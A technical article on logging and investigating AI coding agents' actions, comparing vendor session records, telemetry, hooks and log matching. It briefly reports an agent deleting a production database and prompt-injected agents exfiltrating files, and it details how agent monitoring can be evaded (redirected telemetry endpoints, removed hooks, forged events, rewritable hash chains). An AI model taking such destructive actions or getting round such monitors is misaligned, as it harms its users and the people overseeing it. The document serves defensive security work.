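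The classes also leave out the failure that Railway fixed. Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says that API deletions now have the same delay. Under the old rule, a clearly identified agent with exactly the right permissions could still have destroyed the database if its job included deleting volumes. All four adversaries in Ganesan's threat model are malicious, but PocketOS had no attacker and most needed a way to reverse a mistake.

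### What better logging would have changed

A log can prevent harm only if some control reads it and acts before the call finishes. It can limit harm if someone notices the malicious activity in it while the attacker still has access or before they use what they took. Otherwise, investigators can only use it to explain what happened.

A fuller record of the agent's session at PocketOS would have explained the deletion, but it would not have stopped it or shortened the outage. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane knew about it within minutes. The outage lasted as long as it did because Railway needed time to recover the data.

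The same is true of the transfer in the Copilot test, because no security analyst could respond in 28 seconds. A proxy that blocked unfamiliar destinations might have stopped it, but that is an access control, not a log. A log could still limit later damage. If a company learned within an hour which file had been taken, it could replace the keys before anyone used them.

On the morning of 28 August, the day the attackers behind the Nx theft began publishing private repositories, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked, according to Wiz. Almost 80% worked on the evening of the 29th. By the evening of the 30th, GitHub had revoked tokens in bulk and about 5% still worked. If companies had known about the theft on the 27th, they could have cancelled their engineers' tokens and kept their code private. GitHub had already recorded the suspicious repositories, but that information did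 not reach the people who could act on it.

The company in Google Cloud's account had about two days between the first unauthorised GitHub request and UNC6426's exploration of its systems. An alert during that time could have prevented the destruction in AWS. Based on Wiz's advice for the wider attack, such an alert might look for connections through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and for the user-agent string that the attackers' Python script left in the logs. Wiz also recommends looking for one user who copies many repositories in a short time. A company has to do this within seven days, because GitHub keeps records of git operations for only that long.

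None of these alerts requires the company to know that a coding agent was involved. They fire when an engineer's account behaves unlike the engineer, and security teams have used such alerts for years. Agent-specific records showing what the agent had read and whether anyone approved the command would have helped more at PocketOS, where the account behaved normally until it deleted the database.

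Records of the model's tool calls can also keep an investigator from wrongly blaming the model. Heaton describes research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm adds hooks that run it again whenever a developer opens a project or starts a session with a coding agent. If the agent's client starts the malware, EDR will show the client as its parent program, just as it does for commands the model requested. An investigator with only the process tree could easily conclude that the model had gone wrong, even though it had not requested anything. The investigator would need a record of the model's tool calls to tell the two cases apart.

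## Session records kept by the vendors

Each model call contains the conversation so far, so a vendor that keeps these calls can put them in order and rebuild the session without installing anything on the engineer's laptop. In the auth.ts example, the vendor had all five tool calls and their results by the fourth model call.

The vendor has only the results that the client sends it. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that its transcripts show the requests to Claude and Claude's replies, "not what occurred on the device". If an agent runs an existing project script without reading it, the transcript may contain only the script's name and output.

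The vendor's record may lack the result of a session's last tool call, because the client reports each result in its next model call. If an engineer saw an agent send a request to delete a database and immediately closed the terminal, the record would end with the requested command, and an investigator could not tell from it whether the database still existed.

These records distinguish the model's actions from those of other programs much better. A transcript would contain no tool call for the worm that Unit 42 studied, because the worm ran through a hook. In the Nx attack, the malware's instruction to list valuable files would have appeared as a user message in a session the engineer had not started. A company with transcripts from all its engineers could have searched them for that instruction, but Anthropic did not offer such transcripts for Claude Code until a year after the attack.

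### Anthropic's Compliance API

Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan use the Compliance API to retrieve records of how their employees use Claude, for purposes such as audits and legal disclosure. On 11 August 2026, Anthropic extended the API to Claude Code in beta. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* mentions the terminal and desktop versions, and the documentation now also lists extensions for code editors.

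The API has three endpoints (addresses that a program can query) for sessions on engineers' machines:

- `/v1/compliance/apps/sessions/local` lists sessions, with the user, the product and the times of the first and last recorded activity.
- `/v1/compliance/apps/sessions/local/{session_id}` returns the same details for one session.
- `/v1/compliance/apps/sessions/local/{session_id}/messages` returns the transcript.

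The list can't be filtered by user, so an analyst has to retrieve every session from the relevant hours and pick out the engineer's. The transcript includes the user's ID but leaves the email address blank, so the analyst has to look up the address through one of the other two endpoints.

A transcript contains prompts, the text of Claude's replies, tool calls and the text of their results. It leaves out Claude's reasoning, the client's standing instructions, images and the configuration of MCP servers. Project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` appear as ordinary user messages, so an analyst could mistake text written by a colleague or an attacker for something the engineer typed.

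By default, the API returns the first 10,000 bytes of each tool input and of each text entry in a tool result, but an analyst can request up to about 1 MiB. The limit applies when the transcript is retrieved, so an analyst who finds a result cut off can fetch it again with a higher limit. If a company copies only the default version to its SIEM, rules that expect JSON may fail on the longest commands, because a truncated tool input is no longer valid JSON.

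Anthropic stores the content for six years by default. A company can set its own period, but the limit is 30 days in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data. The period runs separately for each model call, so the beginning of a long session can expire before the end. CloudTrail's Event history covers only 90 days and GitHub's audit log 180 days, so in an old case the company may have the agent's record of a command but no service log to check it against, unless it exported the logs in time.

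The exclusions are more likely to cause trouble than the retention period. The API does not return:

- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers
- sessions that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- Claude Code's cloud sessions, including scheduled tasks
- sessions under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep the content

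An engineer can fall under the first exclusion without noticing, because Claude Code uses an API key they have approved even if they have also logged in with the company's subscription. The cloud exclusion is odd because a company can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on a laptop but not of cloud sessions, which typically run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. The API has separate endpoints for some other products' cloud sessions, but they do not cover Claude Code's.

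Sessions are recorded only after a company enables the Compliance API, and only while engineers are signed in with their Enterprise accounts. Enabling it after an incident does not recover earlier sessions. A failed search does not show that a session never existed, because the API returns the same "not found" error if the session has expired, falls under zero data retention or belongs to an organisation that the analyst's key cannot access.

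Anthropic says new messages usually appear within minutes, and the customer has to search for them repeatedly. This is fast enough for an investigation or a daily review, but too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. A program that starts each search exactly where the last one ended can permanently miss a session whose final call Anthropic was still indexing, so Anthropic recommends overlapping the searches by a few minutes.

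Claude Code's transcript has no field for who approved a tool call, and it does not identify the laptop. If PocketOS had used Claude Code, the transcript would probably have shown how the agent found the token, but not whether anyone had approved the command. Claude Code's OpenTelemetry logging, which a company has to set up separately, adds some details about the machine.

### Copilot session streaming

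GitHub's statements about local sessions seem to conflict. In its guide to reviewing Copilot's audit logs, GitHub says that the logs omit prompts sent to Copilot locally and that "a custom solution is required" to get them. But on 2 July 2026, GitHub announced access to prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients.

The two statements concern different records. The audit log is a searchable list of events on GitHub's website, and analysts still won't find local prompts in it. Session data is a separate feed, although administrators set up its streaming in the audit log settings and GitHub describes its fields on a page about audit log events. The advice about custom solutions is out of date only for companies that can use the feed.

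To use it, a company needs GitHub Enterprise Cloud with enterprise managed users, which are accounts that the company creates and controls. GitHub's list of eligible customers also includes enterprises that store their data in a chosen region. A company whose engineers use their own GitHub accounts at work would normally not qualify, even if it pays for Copilot. An administrator has to enable two settings, one for streaming and one for an API. GitHub still labels the feature a public preview.

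The feed covers Copilot's terminal version, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, and editors from partners such as JetBrains and Eclipse. It also covers the cloud agent, so a company can collect local and cloud sessions in one place. Each record describes one request or one response.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `type` | Whether the record is a request or a response |
| `user_id`, `enterprise_id` | Numbers for the user and the company |
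| `endpoint` | The part of Copilot's API that handled the call |
| `body` | The text of the request or response |
| `@timestamp` | The time, in milliseconds |
| `truncated` | Whether GitHub shortened the body to keep the record within 1 MB |
| `event_id`, `github_request_id` | Identifiers for the record and for the request |

The records have no field for the agent session, the repository or the laptop. Unless the body contains those details, the analyst has to group records by user, time and conversation text. Consecutive requests will also repeat much of the same text, so a long session could reach the 1 MB limit. If GitHub cuts the end of the body, the newest tool results would be lost first.

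GitHub could do more than the other vendors to link model calls with service calls, because it often receives both. When Copilot's terminal version opens an issue, separate GitHub systems receive the model call and the issue, but the documented fields include no identifier shared by the two. For the cloud agent, the audit log has an `agent_session_id`, but even then the streamed records have no field of that name.

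The API returns only the last 48 hours of session data. If an agent sent a secret to the wrong server on Friday afternoon and the company noticed on Monday morning, the API would no longer return the session. The company would have a record of it only if it had already set up streaming to a SIEM or another collector, where it can keep records as long as it likes.

The records describe calls to Copilot's own API. If an engineer connects the terminal version to another model provider, or to a model on the laptop, those calls probably don't appear in the feed.

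### Cursor's audit logs and telemetry export

According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the company's audit logs record changes to roles, API keys, settings and integrations, but not prompts, agent output or generated code. Cursor recommends hooks for logging development work. The logs also omit failed sign-in attempts, which security teams commonly want so they can detect password guessing.

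A few entries can still help an investigation. Cursor records when a user configures or signs in to an MCP server. It also records when a cloud agent loads its secrets, but that entry gives only the number of secrets. The logs are available on the Enterprise plan. The API returns the last seven days of events by default, and an analyst can request older events up to 30 days at a time.

Cursor offers a separate export for the agents' own work through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending metrics, logs and traces to a collector. According to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, the service runs on Cursor's servers and sends data to a collector that the customer operates. It too requires the Enterprise plan.

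Cursor expanded the export during 2026. An earlier version of Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export* listed "no prompt content" among its limitations. *Cursor Docs* (2026), from the release-tracking site Tech Dev Notes, reports that Cursor removed the export's beta label on 26 August. The export can now include prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool results from both local and cloud agents, so a security team that rejected it earlier has reason to reconsider.

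By default, the company receives much less. It might learn that one engineer's agents ran the shell tool 14 times and that two of the calls failed, but not what the commands were or which conversation they belonged to. To get the commands, an administrator has to allow content export for the team, turn on conversation content for the collector, and turn on a third setting called Tool I/O. The second step enables prompts and replies but leaves Tool I/O off. A company could easily stop there and discover after an incident that it had the agent's description of its work but none of the commands the agent ran.

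When Tool I/O is on, Cursor sends two records for each finished tool call, one with the input and one with the result, and both have the same tool-call ID. Cursor limits each record to 8 KiB and each prompt or reply to 32 KiB. The beginning of a command usually fits, but long files and query results don't, so the collector receives only shortened versions of them.

Cursor also replaces text that looks like a credential before it exports a record. If an agent read a `.env` file, an investigator might see that the file contained a token but would have to check the file to find out which one. Cursor says its patterns miss some secrets, so the collector may still receive working credentials.

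The company cannot rely on getting every local session. After each turn (the agent's work on one prompt), Cursor assembles the records from the copy on its servers. If part of that copy is missing, or the export takes more than a few seconds, Cursor may send only some of the records or none. It does not export conversations from before the company turned the feature on, or anything from engineers who use Privacy Mode (Legacy), an older privacy setting.

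Cursor also doesn't export the tool calls made by a local subagent, a second agent to which the first delegates part of a task. It does export the call that starts the subagent. If the subagent deleted a database, the company would have the instruction to the subagent and possibly its report, but not the command that deleted the database.

Cursor's records of cloud agents are easier to link to outside records. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* describes a log entry for each commit that a cloud agent pushes to GitHub. The entry contains the agent's ID and the commit's SHA, the long string that git uses to identify it. Git and GitHub use the same SHA, so an analyst can go from a suspicious commit to the agent's conversation without comparing times or text. Cursor does not produce these entries for local commits or for other code hosts such as GitLab.

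### Cline's prompt storage

Cline usually cannot rebuild a session from model calls, because those calls go to the customer's chosen provider. But Cline says its telemetry can include prompts and responses when customers use Cline's own model services.

Cline's business customers can instead collect conversations from the laptops. According to Cline's *Prompt Storage*, Cline saves every task, including all tool inputs and outputs, in a local file, and a background program can upload these files to a bucket that the company owns on Amazon S3 or Cloudflare's R2. Cline says that prompt storage does not include API keys or secrets, but also that it includes file contents and command output. If the agent reads `.env`, the secrets in it will end up in the bucket.

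The company decides how long to keep the files. The S3 example in Cline's *Prompt Storage* moves them to cheaper storage after 90 days and deletes them after 2,555 days (about seven years). By default, the program uploads every 30 seconds and retries a failed upload up to five times. If more than 1,000 files are waiting, it drops the oldest from the queue. It also skips tasks from before the company turned the feature on, unless an administrator includes them.

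If an upload fails, the original file stays on the laptop, but it is less trustworthy than a record on a vendor's server. The engineer can edit or delete it, and so can any program running under the engineer's account, including the agent. Malware could do so before the upload. Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor build their records from data that has already reached their servers, so a program on the laptop cannot change those records afterwards.

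The bucket has a similar problem. Cline needs an access key to upload files to it, and Cline's *Enterprise Provider Configuration* warns that Cline may write this key into the engineer's project folder. Cline tells companies to list the folder in `.gitignore`, but an agent could still read the key. The permissions in Cline's S3 example let the key read, add and delete files, so an agent could use it to read other engineers' conversations. Cline recommends write-only access where reading is unnecessary, and a company should follow that advice. The example also turns on versioning, so S3 normally keeps the earlier copy when someone deletes or replaces a file.

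It may also be hard to tell whose conversation a file contains. In Cline's examples, the file's path contains a task number but no user name, and the metadata lists the times, the model and the amount of text processed, but not the engineer or the laptop. An analyst might have to match the task number to a folder on someone's laptop. The individual messages in these examples also have no timestamps.

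Cline's extensions for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors apply most of the company's settings. The terminal version applies only the company's rules and workflows, and Cline Desktop applies none of the controls that Cline lists. Engineers using either of these two can choose other model providers and MCP servers. No client applies the setting that is supposed to control YOLO mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval.

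The listed controls don't include prompt storage, so it is unclear whether the terminal version and Cline Desktop upload anything. A company can find out by running a short task in each client and checking the bucket.

### The four vendors compared

The table describes each vendor's fullest session record, which in Cursor's case is the export with all content settings on.

| | Anthropic | GitHub | Cursor | Cline |
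|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sessions | Yes, with an Enterprise login | Yes, from all Copilot clients | Yes, but some may be missing | Yes, from files on the laptop |
| Tool inputs | 10,000 bytes each; about 1 MiB on request | In the body of each record, up to 1 MB per record | 8 KiB each, with known types of secret removed | In full |
| Tool results | Same limits, text only | In the body of later requests, with the same limit | Same as tool inputs | In full |
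| Retention | Six years by default | 48 hours through the API; the company decides for streamed copies | The company decides | The company decides |
| Plan required | Claude Enterprise | GitHub Enterprise Cloud with managed users or regional data storage | Cursor Enterprise | Cline Enterprise |
| Main exclusions | Console keys, other cloud providers, cloud sessions, zero data retention | Other account types; probably calls to other model providers | Local subagents, legacy privacy mode, earlier sessions | Failed uploads and, by default, earlier tasks; terminal and Desktop support unclear |

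Anthropic's record is the easiest to use after an incident because the company doesn't have to store it and can ask for longer excerpts later. Cline's is the most complete when the upload works, but it is also the easiest to tamper with. Since most engineers use more than one agent, a company may need several of these records, each with its own plan, format and gaps.

### The six calls in Anthropic's record

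Suppose the engineer with the failed deployment used Claude Code in a terminal and was signed in with the company's Enterprise account. The analyst lists the sessions from that afternoon, finds the engineer's and retrieves the transcript. The transcript shows, near the top, something the service logs did not contain, the engineer's question about last night's deployment. If hidden text in a bug report had redirected the agent, that text would normally appear in one of the tool results.

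The analyst still has to match the tool calls to entries in other systems' logs. Anthropic gives every tool call an ID, which links the request to its result within the transcript. But an ordinary `aws` or `gh` command does not send this ID to AWS or GitHub, so their logs will not contain it.

Times are approximate because Anthropic gives the same timestamp to all messages it extracts from one model call. In Anthropic's sample transcript, Claude requests a file at 14:02:11 and the result appears at 14:02:38. The client may have read the file in a few milliseconds, at any point in those 27 seconds.

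Step 4 is the easiest to match. After `gh issue create` opens an issue, it normally prints the issue's web address, which the client sends back to Claude. The transcript and GitHub then contain the same issue number, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on timestamps.

For step 2, the transcript contains the `aws ecs describe-services` command, and CloudTrail has an entry naming the same service under the engineer's identity. The command's normal output doesn't include the request ID that CloudTrail records. If CloudTrail has only one such entry in the right half-minute, the analyst can be fairly confident of the match. If the engineer also checked the service by hand in that time, CloudTrail would have two entries, and the analyst would need EDR records from the laptop to tell them apart.

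The transcript clears up much of the confusion about step 6 by showing that the agent read a token in `.env` and later used it to call the deployment API. This is why the API's log names a test application. The analyst can match the transcript to the log by the time and address of the request. The match would be exact if the API returned a request ID with each response and wrote the same ID to its log, and if the agent's command printed the ID. The company's own engineers built the API, so they can add these IDs themselves.

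The analyst cannot reliably match the other three calls to a service's log entry. For step 3, the transcript shows which file the agent downloaded from S3, but CloudTrail has no entry for the download unless the company had paid to log data events. The transcript may not contain the file's contents. If the agent saved the file and never opened it, the contents did not reach Anthropic.

For step 5, the transcript records the MCP server, the tool, the search and the text of the answer. Even if the ticket system logs searches, its entry shows only the team's shared account. A colleague's agent could have searched for the same failed deployment a few seconds earlier, so matching search terms would suggest, but not prove, that the entry came from this session.

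Step 1 has no matching service log, but the transcript shows every key the agent read in `.env`, because Anthropic does not mask credentials. The company then knows which keys to replace. If the agent had run a script that used the keys without printing them, the transcript would show only the command and its output.

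## Recording agent actions on the engineer's machine

Vendors' transcripts leave out some sessions, such as Claude Code sessions that use Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic's transcripts do not show who approved a command. The client on the engineer's laptop has this information whichever account pays for the model. A company can collect it by turning on the client's telemetry, which usually follows the OpenTelemetry standard, or by adding hooks, which are scripts the client runs before or after each tool call.

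### Claude Code's events

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can export metrics, events and traces, all off until someone configures them. Metrics are running totals, such as the cost of a session. An event describes one occurrence, such as a finished tool call. Traces, still in beta, show which step led to which. Security teams mostly need the events, because a SIEM can store and search them like other log entries.

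| Event | When Claude Code logs it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The engineer submits a prompt | The prompt's length, or its text if the company turns that on |
| `api_request` | The client makes a model call | Model, cost and duration |
| `tool_decision` | The client or the engineer allows or refuses a tool call | The decision and where it came from |
| `tool_result` | A tool call finishes | Success or failure, duration and size of the result |
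| `permission_mode_changed` | The session changes mode, for example from Manual to auto | The old and new modes |
| `mcp_server_connection` | An MCP server connects, disconnects or fails to connect | The type of connection and where its configuration is |
| `hook_registered` | A session starts, once for each hook | The hook's trigger and which settings define it |

Every event has a `session.id`. All events between one prompt and the next share a `prompt.id`, and the decision and result for one tool call share a `tool_use_id`. In the failed-deployment example, the analyst could search for the `prompt.id` of the engineer's question to find the events for all six tool calls.

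The `tool_decision` event partly shows whether a person approved the command, which nobody outside PocketOS could determine. If the engineer clicked "Yes" for that one call, the source is `user_temporary`. If the client allowed the call without asking, the source is `config`, which could mean a company policy, a rule the engineer had saved, the current permission mode, or an approval from earlier in the session. The event does not record which of these applied, so the analyst would have to look for an earlier approval or a change of mode in the same session.

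By default, Claude Code's events omit the text of prompts and replies, commands, file paths and the names of MCP servers the user has added. For the six steps, the company would learn only that the agent read one file, ran four shell commands and used one MCP tool.

If an administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, Claude Code adds full commands, file paths, MCP server names and shortened versions of other arguments to its events. The events still include only the size of each result, so an analyst would know that the agent had read `.env`, but not which keys were in it. To export results, the company has to turn on traces and a further setting, or export complete model calls, each containing the whole conversation.

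When tool details are on, the event for a successful `git commit` also includes the commit's SHA, which an analyst can use to match a commit on GitHub to a session on a laptop. Cursor's export supports matching commits to sessions only for its cloud agents.

If the engineer has signed in to Claude Code with a Claude account, its events include their email address. If Claude Code uses an API key or Bedrock, the events identify the engineer only by a random identifier for the installation, and Anthropic tells companies to add the engineer's name themselves. The standard fields do not include the laptop's name, so companies should probably add that too.

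### Fixing the destination

Administrators can put the collector's address in managed settings to stop engineers from sending these events somewhere else, but before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code this did not fully work. OpenTelemetry has one variable for the general address and others for metrics, logs and traces, and the specific ones take precedence. If the administrator had set only the general address, an engineer could redirect the events by setting `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_LOGS_ENDPOINT`. The metrics would still arrive, so the administrator might not notice.

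Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code removes the engineer's specific export addresses at start-up if managed settings contain a general one, so the engineer's addresses can't override the company's. One of the beta tracing features had a similar gap until version 2.1.251. Engineers can still turn off the events, or print them on their own screen instead, unless managed settings also include the variable that selects the exporter. A company therefore has to set both the general address and the exporter in managed settings, and keep old versions off its laptops.

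### Copilot and Cline

On 8 July 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced that administrators could choose where Copilot's VS Code extension and command-line tool send telemetry, and whether it includes content. In August, GitHub (2026) added JetBrains editors. A Copilot trace has one entry for the agent's work on a request, which contains an entry for each model call and tool call. By default, these traces leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments, according to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*.

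GitHub's and VS Code's documentation conflict on whether engineers can override these settings. GitHub's July announcement says that managed values always take precedence over environment variables. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* says that environment variables can override some managed values in the Copilot Chat extension, and tells companies to remove these variables from their machines. VS Code's page is probably right, because it names the affected client and gives a remedy. A company can check by setting one of the variables on a test laptop.

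Administrators can deliver the settings through device management software or through GitHub's servers. Copilot fetches the server's version whenever a user signs in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). That version depends on the GitHub account, so an engineer who signs in with a personal account may not receive it. Settings from device management apply to the machine and take priority over the server's version (GitHub, 2026).

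Copilot can add the engineer's account name and the laptop's name to its telemetry for sessions on an older system, which VS Code's developers plan to remove in February 2027, but not for sessions on the replacement. Administrators can add their own labels, such as a device name, that engineers cannot override.

Cline offers much less. Its opt-in export consists of metrics and logs about usage, errors and performance, according to Cline's *OpenTelemetry Integration*. Cline says this data is anonymous and contains no code or file paths. That protects engineers' privacy, but an investigator can't use the data to find out who ran a command, so a company that needs to know has to use Cline's prompt storage or another source.

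| | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data types | Metrics, events, beta traces | Metrics, events, traces | Metrics, logs |
| Commands | If the company turns on tool details | If the company turns on content | No |
| Tool results | In traces or complete model calls | If the company turns on content | No |
| Engineer's identity | Email, with a Claude login | Optional, in older sessions only | No |

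### How a hook works

Telemetry contains the fields the vendor has chosen. With a hook, the company writes the script, so it can choose what to record from the data the client provides. The client runs the hook, not the model, so hostile text in a bug report cannot simply persuade the model to skip it. If the engineer with the failed deployment had used Cursor, a hook would record step 2 as follows:

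1. The model requests `aws ecs describe-services`. Before running the command, Cursor starts the script that the company has assigned to the event `beforeShellExecution`.
2. Cursor passes the script a message in JSON, a common text format for data. The message includes the event's name and the command.
3. The script replies with `allow`, `deny` or `ask`. Cursor waits for the reply, and `ask` makes it prompt the engineer.
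4. The script adds the time, user, laptop and command to a log file.
5. When the command finishes, Cursor starts the script again for `afterShellExecution`, and the script writes another line.

The first line alone does not prove that the command ran, so an analyst needs both lines. If the script crashes before step 3, Cursor runs the command anyway, unless the company has set that hook to block when it fails. This default is sensible for a hook that only keeps records, since a crash loses one line of the log, but it is much riskier for a hook meant to stop dangerous commands.

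### Elastic's Cursor deployment

Elastic, which sells search and security software, uses a hook script to record Cursor's activity on its own engineers' machines. The script, described in Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, is about 280 lines long and approves every action. It replies to Cursor before doing anything else, so a problem with the log file cannot delay the agent. Elastic considered blocking some actions but decided engineers would uninstall a tool that slowed them down.

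The script writes each record to a file on the laptop, and Elastic's existing monitoring software sends the records to a central database. The first version saved only the user's identity and Cursor's original message. The data was complete but tedious to search, because the same information was in different places for different events. Elastic then gave the tool, command, file path and MCP server their own fields.

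Elastic used device management software to install the script on Macs and Windows machines. It had no such software for its Linux machines, so it used Cursor's administrator console. The console can send a command but not a file, so Elastic put a compressed copy of the script inside the command. Each time a hook runs, the command checks the installed script and replaces it if it is missing or different.

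Elastic had two problems that other companies are likely to have too. Cursor could not run a script from a folder with a space in its name, and gave no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at start-up, so the installation appeared successful on every machine, but no records arrived until engineers restarted Cursor.

Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks, then installed it across the company in May 2026. In the first two months, it collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or about 200 events per machine per day. The number of tool calls was probably much lower than the 13 million in the article's title, because a single shell command triggers three of Elastic's hooks and a file read triggers two.

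Elastic's security team searches the records for several purposes:

| Question | Field to search | What Elastic found or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools do agents use most? | Tool | File reads outnumber shell commands by about four to one |
| Which MCP servers do engineers use? | MCP server | More than 300, and only one or two people use 86% of them |
| Which agents read credential files? | File path | Agents read `.env` files constantly, so look for a sudden increase |
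| Did an agent download a script and run it at once? | Command | Review the matches by hand |

The MCP result is the most useful for an inventory. Elastic had known only about the servers people remembered to mention, and reviewing only the popular ones would have missed almost all the others.

The credential search looks for file paths, so it finds an agent that opens `.env` with Cursor's file tool but not one that runs `cat .env` in the shell. To find the latter, the security team would also have to search shell commands, and they would still miss a Python script that opens the file.

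Elastic acknowledges other limits. An engineer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the engineer can edit the log before it leaves the laptop. Hooks deployed through Cursor's console do not apply to personal Cursor accounts. Elastic does not capture the prompt or the model's reasoning, so security teams can detect an agent following hostile instructions only through its actions.

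### Elastic's Claude Code pipeline

Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes the same security team's earlier system, which uses Claude Code's telemetry instead of hooks. Each laptop sends events to a collector that Elastic runs, which checks a token and passes the events to the database. Niemi's managed settings turn on recording of both prompts and tool details, whereas the Cursor script is meant to leave prompts out.

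If the logs include prompts, an analyst can start from a suspicious command and read the request that led to it. To rebuild a session, the analyst should sort its events by time and use the counter `event.sequence` only to order events with the same timestamp. Niemi suggests sorting by the counter, but this can put events in the wrong order. According to Anthropic, the counter goes back to zero whenever Claude Code restarts, even if the engineer resumes the same session.

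Niemi also recommends matching the events to EDR records by time and laptop. This is good advice, but it works only if the company has added the laptop's name to the telemetry.

### Matching a tool event to a service log

To show what an agent did in AWS or GitHub, the analyst has to match the tool event to an entry in that service's log. In step 2, Claude Code's event contains the `aws` command and the time it finished, and the CloudTrail entry contains the engineer's identity and the time of the request. The two clocks may differ, so the analyst searches a ten-second window.

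If other calls under the engineer's identity average 0.2 a second, the 10-second window contains 0.2 × 10 = 2 unrelated calls on average. The analyst would typically find three entries and not know which one came from the agent. If the other calls arrive independently, the chance that the window contains none of them is e⁻², or about 14%.

Further evidence reduces the number of candidates. In the table, half of the other calls are assumed to come from another machine, and one in 20 of the rest is assumed to check the same service.

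| Evidence the analyst uses | Unrelated calls expected | Chance of no unrelated call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | 2 | 14% |
| Also the host | 1 | 37% |
| Also the command | 0.05 | 95% |
| Also a request ID | 0 | 100% |

The analyst can use the host by comparing the laptop's address with the source address in CloudTrail. The command helps the most because it can be compared with the service name and operation that CloudTrail records. The analyst can also shorten the time window, because Claude Code reports how long each tool call took. If the command ran for two seconds and the clocks agree to within a second, a four-second window is enough and would contain 0.8 unrelated calls on average instead of two.

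These figures are too optimistic if calls arrive in bursts. A script that checks the deployment every second until it succeeds would leave about ten nearly identical entries in the window. Shared accounts make the problem worse. If ten engineers' agents each made 0.2 calls a second through the ticket system's account, the analyst would have about 20 unrelated candidates in step 5 before comparing the search terms.

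Only a shared ID removes the doubt completely, and step 2 normally doesn't have one. But when tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command a trace ID in the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable. The company could have its deployment tool send this ID to the internal API, which could log it. Claude Code can also include the ID in requests to MCP servers that it reaches over the web.

AWS ignores `TRACEPARENT`, but it records the application ID described earlier, which the caller can set. In principle, a hook could add the `tool_use_id` to that application ID before each `aws` command, and it would then appear in CloudTrail. Like other labels the caller can set, it would help more with ordinary investigations than with investigations of hostile activity.

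### Tampering and missing records

Other programs running under the engineer's account may be able to interfere with these records, as with Cline's local files. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default, so there is little time to alter them. Elastic's Cursor system first writes each record to a file that the engineer's programs can edit.

Programs on the laptop may also be able to send false events. Claude Code and Copilot do not pass the collector's token to the commands they start, which prevents accidental leaks, but another program running under the engineer's account can probably read the token from the same place Claude Code does. In Niemi's example, all laptops share one token, so the collector could not tell which laptop had sent an event. Claude Code also supports client certificates. If each laptop had its own, someone who stole one could forge events only from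 that laptop.

In *Soei* (2026), Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose a log that reveals changes to its records. In their prototype, each record includes a hash, a short code calculated from that record and the hash before it. If someone alters an old record, the later hashes no longer match. The prototype detected such a change, and its log took up 20% of the space of the original transcripts.

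The hashes give limited protection because they need no secret key, so a program that can edit the file can recalculate all of them. The prototype checked its entire log of 42,398 events in about a third of a second, and rewriting it would probably not take much longer. To detect this, the company would have to store the latest hash somewhere the laptop cannot change it.

#### Actions the client does not report

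Telemetry and hooks do not solve the problem of the script that fetches 500 customer records, because the client still reports only one command.

They are more helpful with malicious hooks, such as those in the worm Unit 42 studied. By default, Claude Code's `hook_registered` event records whether a hook comes from the company, the engineer or the project's files. If a new project hook suddenly appeared on 200 laptops, the security team would have good reason to investigate, even though the event does not include the hook's script.

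#### Switched-off and missing clients

An engineer can avoid these records by removing a hook, using a client that doesn't produce them, or working on a personal computer. Security teams can detect some of this. Elastic says a machine that is still active but has stopped sending events is suspicious, and recommends comparing the hook records with a separate inventory of installed software. If EDR shows `claude` running on a laptop but the collector has no events from it, the security team should find out why.

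Each client needs its own monitoring set-up. Elastic built one system for Cursor and another for Claude Code. When GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent, it described any client outside a company's policy as a gap. By that description, other vendors' clients are also gaps, because GitHub's settings do not control them.

#### Volume

Storage is rarely the main difficulty. Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 Copilot sessions that one developer ran between April and October 2026, and the transcripts took up 72.6 MB. A thousand similar developers would produce about 73 GB in that time, which is little for a large company to store, though some SIEMs charge by volume.

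Recording complete model calls takes much more storage than recording the conversation once, because each call repeats the conversation so far. If a session has 100 model calls and each adds 5 KB, the conversation is 500 KB long, but the calls total about 25 MB. Claude Code limits this by cutting each exported call to about 60 KB, but a company that relies on the shortened versions may lose part of a long session.

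Long sessions contain a large share of the evidence. In the Intel paper's collection, six of the 45 transcripts were larger than 2 MiB, and a tool that read only 2 MiB of each transcript would miss nearly half of all the data.

### What 45 sessions contained

Khan and Kumar K S searched transcripts of the first author's real work with Copilot in VS Code for text that looked like a credential. They found it in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions. Of those 1,326 records, 44 were the developer's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were arguments to tools.

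There were far fewer secrets than records. The search included anything that looked like a password being set, so some matches may be harmless. The 208 high-confidence matches contained only five different tokens, which the agent had repeated many times, but a thief needs only one working token.

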